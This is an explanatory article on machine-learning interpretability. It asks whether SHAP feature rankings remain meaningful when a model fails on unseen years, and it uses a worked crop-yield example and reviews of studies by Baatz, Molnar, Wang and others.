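# Whether SHAP feature importance can be trusted when a model fails on unseen years

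## What SHAP values and tests on unseen years each measure

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's prediction among the features, or input variables, used to make it. Averaging these shares over many predictions gives a ranking of the features, which researchers widely read as a list of what drives crop yields, illness, prices or floods. Models of these outcomes can do well on test data that resemble their training data but badly on years outside it. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from the ranking when a model fails in this way, and part of the disagreement depends on what SHAP and tests on unseen years calculate.

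*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (Asif, Asif and colleagues, 2026) presents a web application in which a user sets temperature, pesticide use and soil nutrients and gets a predicted wheat or maize yield with a SHAP chart beside it. The chart explains XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees. On randomly chosen test rows, XGBoost reached an R² of 0.994, where 1 is perfect. But a faulty merge had copied each observation nine times, so most of those rows had copies in the training data. When whole years were held out, R² fell to −0.20, worse than predicting the average yield every time. Users would see the same SHAP chart whichever score the developers reported. Baatz (2025), in *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield*, regards the lack of independent tests across time as a persistent problem in studies that rank yield predictors.

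### SHAP values in a model with two features

The invented harvests below, from two regions over four years, are few enough to do the arithmetic by hand.

| Year | Region | Rain (mm) | Hot days | Yield (t/ha) | Predicted yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | North | 400 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 2021 | South | 200 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | North | 200 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | South | 400 | 12 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
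| 2023 | North | 400 | 10 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | South | 200 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | North | 400 | 12 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | South | 200 | 8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

A least-squares fit to the six rows from 2021 to 2023 gives this model:

predicted yield = 2 + 0.01 × rain − 0.2 × hot days

The last column applies it to all eight rows. The fit is close until 2024, when the wetter region has the smaller harvest, as might happen if heavy rain flooded the fields.

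SHAP rests on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Let f be the fitted model, x the row to explain and d the number of features. For any set S of features, the value function v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. To calculate it, one keeps the values of those features from row x, fills in the rest from a set of background rows (often the training data), runs the model on each combination and takes the average. The SHAP value of feature i is then

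φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. The right-hand bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i joins the set. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a reading of the fraction in front: if the features arrive in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. A SHAP value is therefore an average over all possible orders of arrival, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the formula directly in that form. How to fill in the absent features when features are correlated is a matter of dispute. The example avoids it, because rain and hot days are independent in the six training rows: each level of one occurs exactly once with each level of the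 other.

In 2022, South had 400 mm of rain, 12 hot days and a predicted yield of 3.6 tonnes per hectare. The training rows average 300 mm and 10 hot days. With neither feature known, the expected prediction is the average prediction of 3.0. With only rain known it is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4.0, with only hot days known it is 2 + 3 − 2.4 = 2.6, and with both known it is 3.6. Rain raises the prediction by 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 if it is added first and by 3.6 − 2.6 = 1.0 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is +1.0 tonnes per hectare. The same calculation gives hot days a SHAP value of −0.4 in either order.

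The average prediction plus all the SHAP values equals the prediction, here 3.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 3.6. This holds for every model and every row, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input gets no credit, and that a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. For a given value function, only Shapley's formula divides the prediction in a way that meets all three requirements.

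The order of arrival made no difference above because the model is linear. When a feature joins the set, only its own term in the equation changes, from the coefficient times the feature's mean to the coefficient times its actual value. Everything else cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

with βᵢ the coefficient. For rain that is 0.01 × (400 − 300) = 1.0, as before. Anyone checking this against Lundberg and Lee's paper will find the intercept printed as the starting point of the sum, which is right only if the coefficients times the feature means happen to sum to zero. In general the starting point has to be the average prediction, 3.0 in the example and not 2.

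When features interact, the change each one makes to the prediction depends on the order in which they are added. Sarpong and Commey use the product of two features, f = x₁ × x₂, at the point where both equal 1. If absent features take the value 0, adding the first feature leaves the product at 0 and adding the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets one half when averaged over the two orders. If the reference value of x₁ is 1 instead and that of x₂ is still 0, x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ none, even though the model and the prediction are the same. A SHAP value is always relative to a reference, so a chart that omits the reference leaves out part of the result.

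The sum takes much more computation as features are added, because each new feature doubles the number of sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Decision trees are an exception because an algorithm named TreeSHAP uses their branching structure to compute exact values quickly. Asif and colleagues used TreeSHAP for their Punjab charts.

### From single predictions to a ranking

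A ranking needs one number per feature. Averaging signed SHAP values doesn't work because they tend to cancel. In the six training rows, for example, rain contributes +1.0 three times and −1.0 three times. The usual method, according to *Summarize with Caution* (2022), is to average the absolute values over the training rows and sort the features by the result. This average, called the SHAP importance, is 1.0 tonnes per hectare for rain and 0.27 for hot days, so rain ranks first.

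In a linear model, a feature's SHAP importance equals the size of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. A feature can therefore rank high because the model responds strongly to it or because it varies a lot in the rows under study. Importance also depends on which rows are used, so the same equation gives hot days an importance of 0.4 instead of 0.27 over the two rows of 2024.

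The SHAP calculation uses a fitted model, the rows to explain and background rows. It never compares a prediction with an observed harvest, so past harvests affect SHAP values only through the coefficients fitted to them. In 2024, North gets +1.0 for rain and −0.4 for hot days whether its farmers harvested 2.4 tonnes per hectare or 3.6. Computing SHAP values on test rows therefore shows how the model arrives at its predictions for those rows, but not whether those predictions are accurate.

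Permutation importance does use the outcome. The recipe in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a guide to a widely used software library, begins by scoring the fitted model on some data. One then shuffles the values of a single feature among the rows, leaves everything else in place, and scores the model again. After several shuffles, the average loss of score is the feature's importance. LMU Munich's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* gives the same quantity in terms of error:

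importance of feature j = average over shuffles of [ error with feature j shuffled − error with the data intact ]

The error is the average, over all rows, of a loss L(f(x), y), such as the squared difference between the prediction f(x) and the observed harvest y.

With two rows, as in 2024, the only shuffle that changes anything is a swap. The table below shows its effect in a hypothetical 2024 where the harvests matched the predictions exactly, and in the actual data, where the two harvests were reversed.

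| 2024, two rows | Harvests as predicted (3.6 and 2.4) | Actual harvests (2.4 and 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance of rain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SHAP importance of hot days | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error, data intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Rise in error when rain is swapped | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Rise in error when hot days are swapped | 0.64 | 2.56 |

(Random shuffles would leave the two rows in place half the time, which would halve the last two lines but keep the same ranking.) SHAP importance is the same in both columns. Permutation importance ranks rain first in the year that went as expected. In 2024, the year that didn't, it ranks hot days first and gives rain a negative score, meaning the model would have done better with the other region's rainfall. Both measures are correct, because the model did rely on rain in 2024 and this made its predictions worse.

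Permutation importance computed on training data can assign high importance to features that only helped the model memorise that data. If two features carry much the same information, shuffling one leaves the model with the other, so both may look unimportant. scikit-learn's guide also warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one, so it recommends checking predictive power on held-out data before computing importances.

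SHAP values leave out the outcome because of the value function they use, not because of Shapley's formula, which also works with other value functions. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Explanations), which applies the same formula to the model's expected loss. This brings in observed outcomes and gives each feature a share of the model's accuracy. Most charts with "SHAP" in the caption show the prediction-based version.

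### R² and the choice of test years

The usual score in this literature is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the mean of the test data)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a constant guess at the test mean. Despite its name, it can be negative, because the model's squared errors can sum to more than those of the constant guess. In 2024 both errors are 1.2, and their squares sum to 2.88. The mean harvest is 3.0, each region is 0.6 away from it, and those squares sum to 0.72. R² is therefore 1 − 2.88/0.72 = −3. On the six rows used for fitting, the same equation has an R² of 0.98. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, true values of 1, 2 and 3 with predictions of 3, 2 and 1 also give −3. Any predictions that mirror the true values around their mean give this score, because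 each error is twice the true value's distance from the mean.

A model with a slightly negative R² may still beat every forecast that was available at the time, because R² compares the model with the mean of the test data, which no forecaster has in advance. The score also varies widely when there are few test years. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026), a study of Sierra Leone with seven held-out forecasts, reports R² only for completeness and relies on comparing average errors with those of a persistence forecast, which carries the last known yield forward. Beating a simple baseline like this is the clearest evidence of skill. High scores also need to be compared with a baseline. If one region always outproduces another, a model that has learned only the two regional averages can get a respectable R² across regions without any skill in telling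 a good year from a bad one.

The meaning of a score also depends on which rows the researcher sets aside. The eight rows of the harvest table are enough to show how three common ways of setting rows aside differ.

A random split selects test rows without regard to year. If it selects North 2022 and South 2024 for testing, South 2022 and North 2024 stay in the training data. Anything unusual about those two years, such as a drought or a new seed variety, has therefore already influenced the fit, and the test score measures how well the model predicts new rows from years that are also in the training data.

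Leave-one-year-out validation tests a model on all the rows from one year and trains it on the rest. Asif and colleagues train four models, one for each test year from 2021 to 2024, using two rows for testing and the other six for training. They hold out wheat and maize together because both crops have the same national temperature and pesticide figures in a given year, so holding out only one would leave those figures in the training set. However, the model tested on 2022 still trains on 2023 and 2024, so it fills a gap between known years, which is easier than forecasting when yields follow a trend.

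Forward validation trains each model only on years before the one it predicts. A model trained on 2021 predicts 2022, one trained on 2021 and 2022 predicts 2023, and one trained on 2021 to 2023 predicts 2024. The last of these is the equation used throughout the example. This scheme, also called forward chaining or rolling-origin evaluation, is the closest to real forecasting. However, it leaves fewer test years, and the early models train on very little data. Asif and colleagues, whose series begins in 1990, start testing only in 1998.

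In both year-based schemes, a held-out year must play no part in building the model, including choosing features and tuning settings. Otherwise, data from the test year will have influenced the choice of the model being tested.

The SHAP values may also come from a different fitted model than the ones tested. Validation fits a separate model for each test year, while a paper normally prints one SHAP chart. The Sierra Leone study refits its best configuration to the full series after evaluation and computes SHAP values on that model. This uses all the data, but the refitted model has not been tested on any held-out year, and its feature ranking may differ from those of the tested models.

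### Three questions

Readers use feature rankings to try to answer at least three different questions: what the model does, what predicts the outcome in new years, and what causes the outcome. Much of the argument about failing models comes from people using evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

SHAP importance describes what the model does. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for finding out which features a model relies on, regardless of whether they help it on new data. In the harvest example, the model relies on rain in every year, including 2024.

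To find which features predict the outcome in new years, Molnar and colleagues recommend a loss-based measure, such as permutation importance on unseen test data. Here, the unseen data have to be whole years. On the actual 2024 harvests, hot days improved the model's predictions and rainfall made them worse. That result applies only to this model, and rainfall may still have been an excellent predictor of the 2024 harvest. For instance, anything above 350 mm might have drowned the crop, which a straight line fitted to three ordinary years could not express.

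A feature causes the outcome if intervening on it changes the outcome, for example if a farmer harvests more as a result of irrigating. A feature can predict well without being a cause. Calendar year often predicts yields well because varieties and farming practice improve over the decades, but the date itself does not affect the crop. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations, and that these can be read as causal only if certain assumptions hold about the data-generating process (the real relationships that produced the observations), assumptions that authors rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy.

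Many published rankings go from describing what the model does to claiming what causes the outcome. This step depends on an unstated assumption that the model has captured the real relationships. Molnar and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. They write that most interpretation methods describe the model and not the process behind the data, but that a model should also give insight into the process if it approximates it well enough. A negative R² on held-out years is a reason to doubt that the approximation is good enough.

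## The case against interpreting a model that fails on unseen years

Some researchers take that doubt to its conclusion. If a model fails on years it has not seen, they argue, nobody should use its feature ranking as evidence about harvests, patients or prices. The argument has three steps:

1. A SHAP ranking describes a fitted model, so it supports a claim about the world only if the model matches the data-generating process closely enough.
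2. Failure on unseen years is evidence of a mismatch.
3. The ranking of a model that fails on unseen years therefore does not support the claim.

In the harvest example, SHAP ranks rain above hot days. Anyone who concludes from this that rain matters more to farmers in the two regions is relying on a fitted equation that had an R² of −3 in 2024. The conclusion could still be true, and field trials might support it, but proponents of this argument hold that the SHAP chart is not evidence for it. They consider good prediction necessary but not sufficient for trusting a ranking.

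### How often rankings become claims about the world

The argument matters because many researchers read feature rankings as more than descriptions of a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME (a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it). Human coders and a language model classified each paper, and the team settled disagreements. Almost all the papers used SHAP, and almost all ranked features by strength, which is legitimate as a description of the model. But 42.5% also treated the explanations as evidence about the data, compared with 16.1% in leading journals. One paper uses SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another recommends machine learning with SHAP as an alternative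 to ordinary regression.

Dropping the word "predicted" is often enough to turn a description of a model into a claim about fields. For example, "high values of this feature raise the predicted yield" becomes "high values of this feature raise the yield".

In medical research, readers often take important features for causes of disease, and authors may describe them that way without noticing, according to *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a 2026 article on exploratory analysis. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, a systematic review from the same year, covers 59 studies that trained models on labelled cases. The researchers checked whether their results made biological sense in 25 of these studies. Only two teams examined the biology in an outside data source, and only one explicitly tested whether its explanations were stable,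 robust or faithful to the model.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) write in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers studying subjects such as crop yield know they are describing a model, but often imply that their findings also hold in the real world.

### From the model to the harvest

That step is sometimes justified, and Freiesleben and colleagues set out the conditions. They start from the best possible predictor of an outcome Y from features X. For squared error this is the conditional mean, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], which here is the average harvest among all cases with the feature values x. Suppose that Q is the true answer to a question about the world, such as how the expected harvest varies with rainfall, and that a procedure g would return Q if one could apply it to m. Nobody has m, so researchers apply g to their fitted model m̂ instead.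 The resulting error is

model error = d( g(m), g(m̂) )

where d is a distance between two answers. Freiesleben and colleagues require g to be continuous, so that a model close to m gives an answer close to Q. Calculating g from a limited number of rows adds a further error.

By continuity, a model close to m gives nearly the right answer, but a model far from m can also give the right one. A ranking is a coarse summary, so very different models can share it, and some errors don't change it, such as predicting every harvest half a tonne too high. The argument against interpreting a failing model is therefore that the model gives no reason to believe its ranking, even though the ranking may be right.

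Rankings also don't fit this scheme well because they are not continuous. If two features have nearly equal importance, a tiny change in the model can swap their ranks, so even a very good model may put them in the wrong order.

In the same paper's worked example, a neural network predicts the mathematics grades of school students in Portugal from their other attributes, and the aim is to estimate how those grades vary with grades in Portuguese. The confidence band around the estimate is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, and wide outside that range, where there are few students. A model likewise has few extreme harvest years to learn from, so it can be a good guide to ordinary years but a poor one to droughts.

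The account also assumes that all rows are independent draws from one distribution. Harvests from different years often violate this assumption because varieties, prices and weather patterns change. We then need further evidence to extend a conclusion to years outside the training data, and testing the model on whole held-out years can provide it.

This worry is older than SHAP. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) complained that statisticians were drawing conclusions about nature from models that might imitate it poorly. In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) put this concern into two terms that later authors have adopted. *Predictive accuracy* is how well a model approximates the relationships in the data, and *descriptive accuracy* is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. A trustworthy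 interpretation needs both. TreeSHAP's exact calculations help with descriptive accuracy, but they can't make up for a model that has learned the wrong relationships.

Murdoch and colleagues add that the data used to check predictive accuracy must resemble the population of interest. They give the example of a model tested on patients from one hospital, which may not work elsewhere. If the claim is about what drives wheat yields in general, the population of interest includes years outside the training data, so a random split measures accuracy on the wrong population.

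### What a bad score shows

A model can score badly for two reasons. Harvests may depend on things that none of the features record, such as hail or plant disease, and then even the best predictor makes large errors. Or the fitted model may be far from the best predictor. For squared error, the two contributions add up:

E[(Y − m̂(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − m̂(X))²]

The left side is the model's expected error. The first term on the right is noise that no model can remove with these features, and the second is the mismatch. Replacing m̂ with the mean gives the expected error of always predicting the mean, and the noise term stays the same. A negative R² therefore means the fitted model is further from the best predictor than the mean is.

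A low positive R² does not imply this. If the features account for a tenth of the variation in harvests, even a perfect model has an R² of only 0.1. The argument is therefore much stronger against a model with an R² of −0.5 on unseen years than against one with an R² of 0.1, although many readers would call both failures.

However, the equation concerns expected errors, and with only two or three test years, R² can fall below zero by chance. Also, m is the best predictor for the test years, so if the link between weather and harvests has changed since the training data ended, a model may have matched the old link well and still fail.

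Molnar and colleagues list "bad model generalization" among their pitfalls and illustrate it with a simulation, where the true process is known. They draw three features from a uniform distribution and generate the outcome as

Y = X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂ + ε

where ε is random noise and X₃ has no effect. They then fit a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a support vector machine, which in this case can fit smooth curves. To interpret the models they use partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

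| Model | Error on training data | Error on test data | Plots compared with the true process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | High | High | Straight lines that miss the curvature |
| Random forest | Low | Much higher | Noisy curves, especially at the extremes |
| Support vector machine | Low | Low | Closest to the truth |

The random forest would look like a good model if judged only by its training error, but its test error shows that it overfits. The two models that fail on the test data also have less accurate plots than the third, which is consistent with the argument. However, the simulation compares only three models, uses plots instead of SHAP, and takes its test rows from the same distribution as its training rows, so it illustrates the general principle without testing what happens in unseen years.

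### Necessary but not sufficient

Wang and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and rankings on a larger scale. They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from known formulas, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of curved and interacting effects. For each dataset, they searched several model families for the best predictor. They then compared that model's SHAP ranking with the ranking SHAP gives for the true formula, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the two orders are identical.

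On average the rankings agreed well, but in the worst cases the correlation fell to about 0.5, even though these were the best models the search could find. Part of the reason is that several models usually fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and found that they often ranked features differently. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. At most one of those positions can be right, and accuracy scores can't be used to choose between them. Correlated features made the problem worse, because models can use one in place of another and predict equally well.

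That is good evidence that accuracy is not sufficient, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. Wang and colleagues also trained models to reach test accuracies between 70% and 90%, and found that SHAP recovered the true effects better in the more accurate ones. The link was clearest for the direction of effects, where each additional five percentage points of accuracy went with a score about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But even the least accurate models were right at least 70% of the time, so the experiment didn't test models as poor as one with a negative R² on held-out years. For poor models, Wang and colleagues argue that low accuracy means a model has missed key aspects of the process, so no explanation of it can match the truth. This goes too far, because even a perfect model of a noisy process has low accuracy.

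Liu and Udell (2020) had earlier studied weaker models in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*. They reduced accuracy on 25 real classification datasets by training models on smaller and smaller samples. The true feature rankings were unknown, so they measured how consistent each method's ranking was when they resampled the data, and how often it returned its most common top three features. Both scores fell as accuracy fell. XGBoost with SHAP was the most consistent method at low accuracy, so they suggest it may be the best choice when no model predicts well.

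In contrast, a later study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), compared many methods across datasets and found no significant association for any method between accuracy and the stability of its feature importance. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Shrinking the training sample makes a model less accurate and more dependent on which rows are in the sample, so Liu and Udell would see accuracy and stability fall together even if neither affected the other. Both studies measured consistency, but a model can give the same wrong ranking every time. Neither study tested models on held-out years.

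There is also no agreed standard for how accurate a model has to be. scikit-learn's guide advises users to test a model before computing importances, then interprets one with a validation R² of 0.356 on the grounds that this is well above chance. Molnar and colleagues point out that the lowest achievable error is usually unknown, so nobody can say whether a model already fits as well as possible. A fixed threshold, such as an R² of 0.5, would reject good models of noisy outcomes and accept poor models of predictable ones.

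The warning in scikit-learn's guide also covers only features that matter but get low importance in a bad model. Features that don't matter can get high importance in a bad model too, which is a risk for anyone who reads a SHAP chart as a list of what drives yields.

Some applied researchers treat the rule as a matter of degree. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of group cooperation, puts the best of its five models in the main text and the other four in a supplement, with a note that interpreting a poorly performing model may have no practical value. The permutation rankings varied between models below the top feature, while SHAP mostly agreed on the direction of effects. This agreement is some reassurance about direction, but it doesn't establish the order of the features. Murdoch and colleagues write that interpretations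 of less accurate models can still be useful if they are checked by outside means, such as a new experiment. The support then comes largely from the experiment, while the model suggests what to test.

### German winter wheat

Roland Baatz's *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* applies the argument most directly to SHAP and unseen years. It uses winter wheat yields from German districts for 1979 to 2022 and daily weather on a one-kilometre grid. Baatz averaged the weather over each district's wheat-growing land to get weekly, monthly and quarterly features, and added counts of extremes such as frost and heat days.

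Baatz trained four kinds of model. Two of them, XGBoost and random forests, consist of decision trees. The other two, long short-term memory networks and temporal convolutional networks, are neural networks that take in the weather as a sequence. Each had four targets:

- the yield itself
- the yield gap, or how far a harvest falls short of what the district can produce
- the ratio of actual to potential yield
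- the yield anomaly, measured against the district's average over an earlier ten-year period

The feature sets ranged from a single variable to a large collection of weekly weather figures. The simplest setup, a reference run for the tree-based models, used only the district's mean yield.

For validation, Baatz held out all of 2004, when the national harvest was good, and all of 2018, when it was poor. The test set was a random 10% of the remaining rows from 2000 to 2022.

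All four algorithms had a positive R² on the random test set, but each had some setups in which R² fell below zero on the held-out validation years, 2004 and 2018. Many other setups stayed above zero on both. A higher test score tended to go with a higher validation score among the tree-based models but with a lower one among the neural networks, so choosing a network by its test score would tend to favor one that did worse in the held-out years.

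Baatz then computed SHAP values for the tree-based models regardless of their scores, and classed the models as effective, degrading or underperforming. XGBoost and random forests gave similar importances. The degrading and underperforming models tended to have fewer features and larger SHAP values, while most importances in the effective models were small. Baatz suggests that the failing models relied too heavily on a few spurious correlations, and concludes that a failing model can still produce "seemingly credible" importances and that interpreting a model is valid only if it demonstrably generalises.

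### How much of the German result holds up

The difference in SHAP values has a simpler explanation. By local accuracy, each row's SHAP values sum to its prediction's distance from the average. A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, so averaging over rows gives

sum of the SHAP importances ≥ average distance of the predictions from their mean

In the six training rows of the harvest example, the importances sum to 1.27 and the predictions are on average 1.0 from their mean. With d features, the average importance per feature is at least that distance divided by d. If a model's predictions are on average 0.6 tonnes per hectare from their mean, its importances must average at least 0.2 with three features and at least 0.02 with thirty. Baatz's setups differ in this way, since the same nine months of rainfall can enter a model as nine monthly features or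 as several dozen weekly ones. Models with fewer features would tend to have larger SHAP values per feature even if they predicted perfectly.

The different targets make the importances even harder to compare. SHAP values have the units of the prediction, so importances for yields in kilograms per hectare are a thousand times larger than the same importances in tonnes, and neither is comparable with importances for an anomaly in per cent. Baatz describes no rescaling. The paper also defines the targets confusingly, giving a typical range in per cent for the absolute yield gap and a range in tonnes for the percentage gap. A fair comparison would use models with the same target and the same number of features, or divide each importance by the model's total.

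The claim that the failing models' rankings looked credible is not based on any measurement. Baatz did not ask agronomists to rate the rankings or compare them with known effects of weather on wheat. The similarity between the XGBoost and random forest rankings shows that two related algorithms used the same data and features in similar ways. Without a known true ranking, the study can't show that the failing models ranked features wrongly.

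The test on unseen years is also limited. Weather affects many districts at once, and Baatz notes that yield anomalies are spatially correlated. The district harvests of 2018 are therefore closer to one observation than to hundreds when testing how a model performs in a new year. Baatz also chose 2004 and 2018 because they were unusual, so the test doesn't show how the same models would have done in ordinary years. The paper plots the R² scores without giving their values, so a reader can't tell how many models scored slightly below zero and how many failed badly.

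It is also unclear which data Baatz used for tuning. The paper describes cross-validation that respects the order of years, but then says that each model was tuned to minimise its error "on the validation set", which could mean 2004 and 2018. If so, the validation scores are too favourable. That would cast doubt on the models that passed and strengthen the evidence against those that failed, since they did badly even with this advantage. They also had the advantage of training data from both before and after each held-out year, so they were filling gaps rather than forecasting.

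The reference run raises a problem for the models that passed. Its only feature was the district's mean yield, yet it had relatively high R² scores on the test set and in the validation years, and only a few models did better. A model can therefore pass on unseen years largely by predicting higher yields in districts that usually have good harvests. Its SHAP ranking would then reveal little about what makes one year better than another, which is what most readers of a chart full of weather variables want to know. To support claims about weather, a model should have to score a higher R² than the reference run, not just one above zero.

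A narrower finding still holds, and it doesn't depend on the size or plausibility of the SHAP values. With the same data, all four algorithms produced models that passed a random test and failed in 2004 and 2018. SHAP returned importances for the tree-based models whether they had passed or failed, as it does for any fitted model, including one that Molnar and colleagues trained on pure noise. A researcher with only the random test score and the SHAP chart would have had no warning of these failures. This supports Baatz's recommendation to test on independent years before interpreting a model. The stronger conclusion, that a failing model's ranking is not evidence about wheat, comes from the general argument and not from the German data.

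## The case that SHAP still describes a failing model correctly

SHAP values describe the fitted model and are calculated without observed outcomes, so the model's errors on unseen years don't make them wrong. On this view, Baatz's SHAP charts accurately describe even the wheat models that failed in 2004 and 2018, and the only mistake is reading the charts as descriptions of wheat.

Explaining a failing model can also help its developers find out why it fails. Suppose a tree-based model of wheat yields does well on a random split but badly on later years, and its SHAP chart ranks calendar year first. Trees can split only at years within the training data, so the model's predictions stop responding to the date once the training period ends. If yields keep rising, its forecasts will fall further behind every season. The ranking shows the developers that they need to fix how the model uses calendar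 year, even though it is useless as a list of what makes wheat grow.

### A model trained on noise

As an extreme case, Molnar and colleagues drew 20 features and a target independently from uniform distributions, so no feature was related to the target. They then fitted XGBoost with default settings to a small sample. The best possible model would have predicted the average every time, but XGBoost learned chance patterns in the training rows. SHAP importance identified the features that the model used, while permutation importance on test data was close to zero for all 20.

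Both results are correct. Because the features are independent, a row with one value shuffled is as typical as an original row, so the predictions keep the same spread. The target is unrelated to the predictions before and after the shuffle, so the expected error also stays the same. Permutation importance on test data is therefore zero on average, whatever the model has learned. SHAP importance is above zero because the features affect the predictions.

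Those movements are also what makes the model fail. For a target Y that is unrelated to the features,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = Var(Y) + Var(f(X)) + (E[f(X)] − E[Y])²

Always predicting the mean of Y would leave only the first term. Any variation in the predictions adds to the error and pushes R² below zero, and SHAP values divide this variation among the features. A developer can therefore use SHAP values to find which features the model has overfitted. Permutation importance on test data can't identify them, because it is about zero both for features the model ignores and for features it overfits badly.

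A model can also rely on irrelevant features because it is too simple. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used real health-survey records to simulate an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model gave increasing weight to features that did not affect the outcome, presumably because these helped it approximate the curve. An accurate description of that model has to include those features.

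### Four kinds of relevance

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) classifies importance measures by how they define a feature with no importance. These definitions make it easier to say what SHAP gets right in the noise experiment.

| Kind of relevance | A feature is irrelevant if | Relevant features in the noise experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's prediction | Those the model uses |
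| Statistical | it carries no information about the outcome, either alone or once the other features are known | None |
| Predictive | the best model without it has the same expected error as the best model with it | None |
| Causal | intervening on it would not change the distribution of the outcome | None |

Functional relevance depends only on the prediction function, so a failed test does not affect it. A failing model's SHAP ranking can be good evidence of this kind of relevance.

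Predictive relevance concerns the best model of a given type, which may differ greatly from the fitted model. Rain could therefore have been relevant in this sense in 2024, even though its permutation importance in the harvest model was negative.

Raskutti and colleagues point out that a conclusion about importance can be stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance. Refitting the model doesn't change which kind of relevance the conclusion concerns.

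### True to the model or true to the data

Whether SHAP values describe only the model depends on how the calculation fills in the absent features. There are two main ways to do it:

- *Interventional* SHAP takes the missing values from background rows without regard to the known ones.
- *Observational* SHAP fills in values that are typical given the known ones. If the known feature is a hot July, for example, it uses the rainfall that usually accompanies hot Julys.

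The two methods agree when features are independent, as in the six training harvests. When features are correlated, Chen and colleagues describe interventional values as true to the model and observational values as true to the data. They show the difference with a linear model that predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using records of 25,535 Americans. The model does not use body mass index, so interventional SHAP gives it no credit. Observational SHAP gives it some, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses, so knowing it changes the expected prediction.

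Whether interventional or observational SHAP is better depends on the purpose. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one at a time, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional rankings, because some features near the top of the observational rankings had little or no effect on the model.

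Another test used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit from the genes the model had kept to correlated genes it had dropped.

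This does not show that observational SHAP can correct the ranking of a failing model, because "the data" here means the correlations among the features, and neither method uses the outcome. Spreading credit helped with the genes because the lasso had already found some of the right ones or close substitutes for them, which a model trained on noise would not have done.

The claim that SHAP accurately describes a failing model is therefore strongest for interventional values. TreeSHAP, as Lundberg and colleagues released it in 2019, offered these only as an option. By default, it estimated the effect of absent features from the paths that training rows take through the trees. If researchers write only "SHAP" in a caption, readers have to guess which method they used.

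### Finding a fault by explaining the error

SHAP can diagnose a model's failures more directly when it explains the model's error instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues apply Shapley's formula to the loss on each row, using the observed outcome. A feature gets a negative value if using it reduced the error and a positive value if using it increased the error.

In 2024, for example, North harvested 2.4 tonnes per hectare and the model predicted 3.6, so the squared error with both features known is 1.44. Filling in absent features from the six training rows gives an expected squared error of 1.47 with neither feature known, 2.67 with only rain known and 1.04 with only hot days known. Adding rain first raises the error by 2.67 − 1.47 = 1.20, and adding it second raises it by 1.44 − 1.04 = 0.40. The average, +0.80, is the loss-based SHAP value of rain. The same steps give −0.83 for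 hot days, and South's values for 2024 are identical.

| Average over the rows | Rain | Hot days |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance, 2021–2023 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| SHAP importance, 2024 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
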